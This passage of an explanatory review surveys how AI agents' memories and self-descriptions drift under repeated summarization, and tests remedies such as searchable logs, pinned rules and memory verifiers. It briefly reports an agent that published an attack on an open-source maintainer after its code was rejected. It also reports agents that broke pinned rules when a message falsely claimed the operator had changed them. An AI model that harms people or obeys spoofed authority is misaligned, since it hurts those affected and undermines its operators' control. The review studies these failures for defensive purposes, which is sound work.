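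Neither experiment involved repeated summarization. An agent can also act differently after compaction for reasons unrelated to its self-description. Sourati and colleagues found that compaction pushed some weaker agents into loops. Among models that tended to stop early, the share of long, repetitive runs rose from 11% to 23%. The tasks involved only finding answers in data and the memory contained no self-description, but an observer might still think that such an agent had come to doubt itself.

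The same difficulty arises outside the laboratory. In early 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Matplotlib programming library, after the project rejected its code. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* cites Shambaugh's account as a case of personality drift, and its researchers didn't let their own agents edit SOUL.md, the character file, to try to prevent similar drift. But according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator switched the agent between several AI models. Switching models could alter an agent's manner even if its character file stayed the same, so the case is weak evidence that self-edits caused the attack.

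### When trained character holds

An agent's behavior depends on the character its model acquired in training as well as on its notes, including any that have been altered. After compaction, agents continued to follow safety norms from training even when they stopped following company rules, and a model's general character could be equally hard to change.

The largest relevant study, *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026), collected 57 real sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, containing 169 compactions. At various points, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, such as what its favorite programming language was. They then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the rest of the session. A judge model rated from 0 to 3 how closely the answer matched the way an AI assistant usually responds, for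 example by saying that it has no favorites. For comparison, the model answered the same questions after meaningless filler text of equal length.

Real coding sessions changed how models answered. In tests of 23 models on one long session, the average score of 17 changed by at least 0.3 points. But compaction made almost no difference. Across the 169 compactions, the gap between real sessions and filler changed by an average of −0.03 points, within the ±0.08 range the researchers had set in advance as negligible. The gap was already there at the first checkpoint in a session and shrank slightly afterwards. When asked directly who they were, the models still gave almost perfectly standard answers.

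This is the best evidence against the idea that each compaction pushes an agent's character a little further, but five judge models disagreed about the size and even the direction of the overall gap. The questions also measured only manner and stated preferences, and an agent can keep its usual manner while holding a false belief about its own record. Recent models also vary in susceptibility. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points, while GPT-6 hardly shifted.

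Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated an agent that was assigned the persona "Paul" but one day began to refer to Paul as someone else. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and performed scheduled automatic checks. These repeated checks had not worn the persona away, though Fraile Navarro first suspected they had. The agent showed no failures in 46 tests with the persona in the system prompt on every turn.

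The cause was a software fault that left the persona out of the system prompt whenever a session resumed, although the conversation history was intact. When Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault, 37 of 40 sessions showed at least one sign of failure. The failure rate was already 10 out of 10 after a single check, and more checks didn't raise it. The agent typically fell back on its trained identity and said it was Claude. Putting the persona back into the system prompt made the agent adopt it again in every session where this was tried, including five in which the agent had treated Paul as someone else earlier in the conversation.

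Information about Paul was still in the history, but the agent no longer spoke as Paul. An agent could likewise have a note saying "I am careless" in its context without adopting it, particularly if the note conflicts with its training. The sentence would probably matter more in a character file that the software copies into the system prompt on every turn. The history did have some influence, however, since the persona survived in all 20 sessions when the last exchange before the fault was with a person who treated the agent as Paul.

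The experiments also show that an agent's normal behavior is poor evidence that its self-description is intact. Some agents went back to chatting normally after the user corrected them. But when asked who was speaking, only 1 of 18 still answered primarily as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 agents whose persona had stayed in the system prompt.

### When the new description is accurate

Some changes to a self-description are improvements. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergi-PersonaOS*, argue that agents in long relationships with people should develop through experience. They separate an agent's passing state from its more lasting beliefs about itself, and would revise those beliefs only when events provide evidence for the change. On this view, a profile that was never revised would also become less accurate as the agent's record grew.

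Suppose the agent in the branch example has cleaned up branches 200 times. Repeated summarization could reduce that history to "I am careless" whether the agent deleted the wrong branch once or 30 times. The description would be unfair after one mistake, but after 30 it would be crude and still contain a warning that the user would want the agent to remember.

A better summary would be "When an instruction about branches is ambiguous, ask before deleting." This leaves out the event and how often it happened, but it keeps the condition under which the mistake occurred and includes a way to avoid it. A large distance from the original note wouldn't make it a bad revision.

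The boundaries about self-deception that agents wrote in the desert simulation could be accurate in the same way. An agent that stood still while its water ran out, and described this as a strategy, would have good reason to write that it shouldn't rationalize inaction. The simulation logs every action, so researchers could check whether the agents that wrote those boundaries had been idle. Ng and colleagues have not yet made that comparison.

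## Does keeping the original record or checking each summary stop the drift?

Better instructions and trained summarizers reduce the damage from rewriting but don't prevent it. Other remedies are meant to limit the harm when a summary is wrong. A developer can keep the raw record so that the agent can look things up, exempt certain text from rewriting, or have a model check each new memory before the agent saves it. All three have worked in some tests and failed in others. The invented agent that deleted a branch and ended up with the note "I am careless" is a useful test case for each.

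### A searchable log

Memory is reversible if the agent can still recover a dropped detail from the raw record. Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026), in *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, built a very simple version called GrepMem. The agent still summarizes its context when the context fills up, but software also appends every message, tool call and tool result to a plain text file. After the first summary, the agent gets a tool that searches this file for a pattern of characters, much like the Unix command grep. The tool lists the matching lines, oldest first, or just counts them.

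The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, separately for each way of managing memory. Its context window was 32,768 tokens. They then tested it on several tasks:

- ContextBench feeds the model between 33,000 and 968,000 tokens of records and asks 24 questions only at the end. Some runs ask for exact values, others for particular log entries or counts of them.
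- A research task poses three hard questions at the start, and the agent searches a collection of documents for up to 60 turns.
- AMA-Bench shows the model a recording of another agent's work in pieces, then asks about it.

| Memory | Exact values | Log entries | Research questions | Another agent's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 13.9% | 6.6% | 38.1% | 45.2% |
| Old tool results removed | 20.7% | 6.6% | 34.8% | 44.9% |
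| MemGPT-style memory | 99.9% | 50.0% | 39.9% | 45.4% |
| Summaries plus searchable log | 97.4% | 95.3% | 46.9% | 46.1% |

On ContextBench, any record could turn out to matter, so a short summary was likely to leave out the one needed. The log made up for this almost completely and used only 19% more tokens than summaries alone. This agrees with the twelve-fact experiment and with the finding that raw solutions helped GPT-5.4 more than its own lessons did. On AMA-Bench, the log hardly helped, and the agent used 2.3 times as many tokens. Many of the questions there concern causes and changes of state, which a summary can preserve.

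The 8.8-point advantage on the research questions is weaker evidence for keeping the log than it seems, because much of it comes from training that made the summarizing agent worse. Before training, the model scored 45.2% with summaries only and 40.9% with the log. Training lowered the summaries-only score by 7 points and raised the log score by 6. The trained log agent scored only 1.7 points higher than the untrained summarizing agent.

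Keeping everything is also not enough if the agent searches badly. The MemGPT-style system, modeled on an older design with a notepad and an archive, also kept all its old messages searchable but answered only half of the log questions. It may have done worse than GrepMem because its search matches a fixed phrase and counts whole messages, while GrepMem's patterns can combine conditions and count single lines. Training also contributed to GrepMem's result. Before training, it scored 75.0% on the log questions with the same kind of log and the same tool.

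In the branch example, the log would still contain the user's ambiguous instruction, the delete command and the restoration. But the agent's note now reads "I am careless" and doesn't mention a branch. Searching for "careless" would turn up little except earlier summaries, which GrepMem also logs and labels as such. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of search works poorly when the agent can't think of the right words.

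The log also grows without limit. It takes up little storage, since a million tokens of English is only about four megabytes, but searches can return too many matches to read easily. If the agent has cleaned up branches 200 times, and each cleanup left ten lines containing the word "branch", a search for that word matches 2,000 lines. GrepMem shows at most 30 matches per page, so reading them all would take at least 67 pages. A complete log can also contain private information, and Yang and colleagues recommend limiting access to it and how long developers keep it. Once a developer deletes old entries to meet such a limit, the agent can no longer recover them.

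### Cutting text without rewriting it

*CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach and discards much of the old history. When the context fills up, a program shortens it by fixed rules, without calling a model. It keeps the system prompt, the user's first message and the most recent turns in full. From older turns, it keeps up to 300 characters of each of the model's thoughts, up to about 150 characters of each command, and any tool result of 500 characters or fewer. It drops longer results, which the agent can usually recover by rerunning the command.

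At the next compaction, the program discards the shortened block and applies the rules only to what has happened since. In the earlier notation, Sₙ is C(Hₙ) instead of C(Sₙ₋₁ + Hₙ), and C only deletes text, so no text goes through C twice. Errors can still spread, as they can with notes that an agent only adds to, because the agent has the previous block in its context when it writes each new stretch of history.

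The researchers tested the model Kimi K2.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. With its context limited to 16,000 tokens, the model solved 61.4% of the tasks with cutting, at 19 cents per task, and 55.5% with summaries, at 26 cents. With its full context, it solved 59.2% at 40 cents. In Claude Code, running on GLM 5.3 Flash, the score was 76.7% with cutting and 71.0% with the built-in compaction at a similar context size.

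The gap isn't widest on the longest jobs, as we would expect if chains of summaries caused most of it. On KernelBench, an agent spends 400 steps making programs for graphics chips run faster, and one job can exceed a million tokens. The final programs ran 3.58 times as fast as the originals with cutting and 3.47 times as fast with summaries, at almost the same cost. The agent can reread its programs in files, which may have protected it from damage to its summaries, as Salle and colleagues argued about their own long tasks.

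The drawback of this method is that the agent forgets. An instruction the user gives midway through a job disappears from the context by the second compaction, unless the agent has repeated it. These benchmarks hardly test for this kind of forgetting, because the task is in the first message, which the program always keeps. In the branch example, the program would copy the delete command word for word and would never write "I am careless". But one compaction later the command would be gone, and the agent would have no record of its mistake to learn from.

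### When a good summary keeps the agent from looking

Nguyen and colleagues also suggest why summaries might do harm even when the model can still read the original. They argue that when a summary is mostly right, the model treats it as complete and doesn't go back to the original.

To support this, the researchers counted how often agents reread files on SWE-bench Verified, using Kimi K2.7 and a limit of 16,000 tokens. With the full context, agents reread files they had already opened 10.9 times per task. Cutting context added 5.0 rereads, while summarizing it added only 2.4. Summarizing was also the only method with which agents opened slightly fewer new files than they did with the full context. The researchers' explanation is that a missing tool result leaves a visible gap, while a fluent paraphrase hides it.

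The summaries may also have contained what the agent needed, which would explain the counts. The success rates don't rule this out, since the agent solved 71.3% of these tasks with cutting and 70.3% with summaries, a difference small enough to be chance. A better test would be to put a known error into a summary and check whether the agent returns to the file.

Even so, the argument is right that reversible memory has a weakness, because the raw record helps only if the agent suspects something is missing. In the earlier example of a server timeout, the note "The timeout is 30 seconds" gives no hint that the original made an exception for uploads, so even an agent with a perfect log would have no reason to search it.

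### Archiving one result at a time

One way to make gaps visible is to leave a marker where the text used to be. In the system that Franke (2026) describes in *Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents*, the model that does the work chooses which tool results it no longer needs and writes a short note for each. Software replaces each result with its note and a reference to the exact original in an archive. The model can use that reference to restore the original. The model can't archive the user's messages or its own.

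Franke compared this with keeping the whole history in context. An agent running on GLM-5.3-Flash had to fix the failing checkout in a demo web shop, then do an unrelated programming task in the same session.

| | Whole history | Archiving |
|---|---|---|
| Main tests passed | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Tokens in the final prompt | 912,492 | 231,951 |
| Total input tokens | 45.8 million | 23.0 million |
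| Estimated cost | $4.38 | $1.28–1.44 |
| Time | 29 minutes | 34 minutes |

The archiving agent replaced 26 results totaling 2.2 million characters with notes of fewer than 10,000. But the comparison covers only one pair of runs, and the two agents saw different material. Shortly before finishing the first task, the agent with the whole history received one search result of almost 2.5 million characters. At roughly four characters per token, that result alone would account for most of the difference in length between the final prompts.

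Archiving did less well in other tests. When agents built an application, the final prompt was 6% longer with archiving. In an earlier browser task, the archiving agent used 63% fewer tokens but scored 4 out of 12, while the other agent scored 6. A repeat of the archiving run also scored 6, but Franke ran it only after seeing the weak result and doesn't treat it as a replacement for the first run.

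In the web shop test, the agent never retrieved anything from the archive. Its notes may have been sufficient, or it may have failed to notice when they weren't. The archived copies matched the originals exactly, so the storage works, but we still don't know whether an agent will use it when it needs to.

For the agent that deleted a branch, this design would keep the user's instruction and later correction word for word and reduce only the command output to notes. That would preserve what the rewriting lost, unless a separate compaction step later summarized the messages.

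### Exempting rules from rewriting

Constraint pinning, which Chen tested as a remedy for lost rules, protects chosen sentences from every kind of compaction. Software copies the rules out of the conversation, inserts them word for word after each compaction, and checks that the new context still contains them. Pinning brought violations back to 0% in the main test. It adds little to the context, since a 47-token rule takes up less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history.

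A constantly repeated rule could make an agent refuse too much, so Chen also tested requests that the rules allowed, such as emailing a colleague or buying something below the spending limit. Agents completed 99% of these requests with pinned rules, compared with 90% when the rule was left unpinned in the full conversation. Pinning still worked when the relevant rule was among 15 irrelevant ones.

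Pinning the rules worked less well when a recent message claimed that the operator had replaced them. Agents then broke the original rule in 17% of runs, and adding a statement that nothing in the conversation could override the rule reduced this only to 10%. Chen argues that this happens because a model can't reliably tell from text alone who has the authority to change a rule, so real changes need a separate channel. This also matters in ordinary use, because people change their minds and a pinned rule that nobody can update will eventually be wrong.

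Someone also has to decide what to pin. Chen's method needs a rule that software can find and quote, so it misses rules that people only imply. Suppose the user restores the branch and remarks that a colleague was still working on it. This implies that the agent should check whether anyone is using a branch before deleting it, but the user hasn't stated a rule for the software to copy. If the developer instead pinned every sentence that might matter, a thousand sentences of 47 tokens each would take up 47,000 tokens, and the developer would soon need to summarize them.

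When the software pins a note matters as much as which note it pins. Pinning the agent's first note keeps the words "once" and "ambiguous" through every later compaction. After two rounds of rewriting, the note has become "I am careless", and pinning it then preserves that version.

### Checking a memory before saving it

A developer can have a second model call, the verifier, decide whether the history supports a new memory, instead of protecting the original wording. The agent saves the memory only if the verifier accepts it. Liu and Zhao tested this on 391 memories that models had extracted from long conversations. The history supported 313 of them but not the other 78.

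Each memory cited the passages it came from. In the simplest version of the check, the verifier received only those passages. In the second, it also received up to 12 others found by searching the earlier conversation. In the third, it received the same passages and was told to consider every separate claim in the memory. For example, "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" requires evidence of the move, the job, and a causal link between them.

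| Verifier | Check | Unsupported memories accepted | Supported memories accepted | Supported memories with incomplete citations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Cited passages | 85% | 90% | 82% |
| Qwen | Wider history | 81% | 90% | 94% |
| Qwen | Wider history, each claim | 77% | 91% | 93% |
| Gemma | Cited passages | 67% | 84% | 58% |
| Gemma | Wider history | 77% | 97% | 96% |
| Gemma | Wider history, each claim | 59% | 94% | 92% |
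| Llama | Cited passages | 83% | 95% | 86% |
| Llama | Wider history | 90% | 97% | 98% |
| Llama | Wider history, each claim | 88% | 97% | 97% |

Nearly half of all the memories lacked enough support in their own citations, but searching the wider history found enough support for about 60% of those. A verifier that checks only the citations will therefore reject many true memories because they were poorly cited.

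The check was poor at filtering out false memories. Even with the most thorough version, Qwen rejected about 18 unsupported memories and 29 supported ones. The unsupported share of what the agent would save fell only from 20% to 17%. Gemma did better, bringing it down to about 14%.

Memories that join true parts into a false whole, like the one about Tim's violin, are hard to catch. In a controlled test, Liu and Zhao scattered related facts through a conversation and proposed a memory that joined them in a way the conversation didn't justify. Qwen caught only 9% of these memories when it judged each one as a whole and 11% when it checked each claim. Related facts evidently make an unjustified conclusion look supported. When the researchers replaced those facts with irrelevant passages, the verifiers accepted at most 10% of the false memories, down from between 65 and 88%.

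More detailed checking can also lead verifiers to reject valid memories. Liu and Zhao took valid memories and asked the verifiers to check four additional true statements, without changing the memories or the evidence. Qwen's acceptance rate fell only from 99.4% to 98.1%, but Llama's fell from 97.4% to 35.5% and Gemma's from 93.3% to 2.6%. If Gemma had judged each extra statement independently, it would have had to reject true statements more than half the time to cause this drop. More likely, its confidence fell as the list grew. Qwen's confidence also fell for nearly every memory, but usually not far enough to change its decision.

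Strict checking is also risky, because losing a memory can do as much harm as distorting it. On questions that depended on a particular memory, replacing it with a distorted version raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, and removing it raised the rate by 93 to 99. A searchable log should reduce the harm from a wrong rejection, since the agent could still find the original, but only if it searched the log.

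A verifier that compared "I am careless" with the full log would have good grounds to reject it. But if it saw only the previous version of the note, "I sometimes delete things by mistake", the new one would seem fairly reasonable. The verifier has to check each summary against the raw record, or it will approve each small step away from that record.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

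The chance that a false memory gets through is the chance that the summarizer makes an error multiplied by the chance that the checker misses it. If 20% of new memories contain an error, a checker that misses 30% of them leaves errors in 6% of all proposed memories. A checker that tends to make the same mistakes as the summarizer might miss 80%, which would leave errors in 16%. A developer who tests this checker on randomly planted errors could measure a 30% miss rate and not discover that it misses 80% of the summarizer's own errors.

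Using a different model as the checker might help, but models share some habits, and all three of Liu and Zhao's verifiers accepted most of the unsupported memories. Another option is to give the checker different evidence. In *StateAct* (2026), a separate checker decides whether an agent operating a computer has finished its task. The checker receives the original instruction and access to the machine, but nothing the agent wrote about its work. It has to find the result in the actual file or application, and it ignores evidence that exists only in a side file the agent made. If it finds a fault, the agent gets up to three chances to fix it.

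This works for facts that leave a trace outside the agent's memory. Such a checker could look in the repository and confirm that the branch is back. It couldn't learn from the repository what the user had originally meant, and it couldn't determine from any file whether the agent is careless.

### Reviewing changes to a persona

Some developers apply the same idea to an agent's stored persona. According to Fu and colleagues, *Verification-Gated Persona State Transitions* (2026) separates a fast-changing memory of events from a slower-changing persona and uses verification to control which updates reach the persona. *A Multi-Timescale Recursive Self-Improvement Engine for Open-Ended Persona Growth* (2026) treats memories as evidence about the persona but doesn't let them change it directly. An agent built this way could remember deleting a branch without recording itself as "careless" in its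 profile.

A reviewer needs a record of how an agent's profile changed, as well as the finished profile. *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (2026) proves a simple version of this point. Suppose two agents have identical profiles, but one profile resulted from an approved change and the other from an unapproved one. A test that examines only the profile can't tell the two cases apart.

Fu and colleagues built such a record into *Emergi-PersonaOS*. A proposed change to the persona must cite the events behind it and state the situations it applies to. The reviewer must narrow any change based on a single episode, and postpones it if the evidence is still too weak. The system then tests the change on a frozen copy of the persona. It keeps every version and the rejected proposals.

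They tested this on a television character, building the persona from the first season and reviewing it after each of the next six. The test took more than 2,300 model calls. The reviewer approved a change every time, although in four of the six reviews the evidence came from one episode or was only partly consistent. A separate reference procedure also supported a change each time, but it relied on a language model too, so the agreement is weak evidence that the decisions were right. Because every review led to a change, the test doesn't show whether the reviewer would reject a bad one.

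Under these rules, one deleted branch shouldn't be enough to record "careless" as a trait. The reviewer would have to narrow the claim to ambiguous instructions about branches, or wait for more evidence. If the reviewer approved the trait anyway, a developer could restore the old profile from the saved versions. As in Tallam's experiment, though, the agent might not return to its old behavior if it keeps other memories formed in the meantime.
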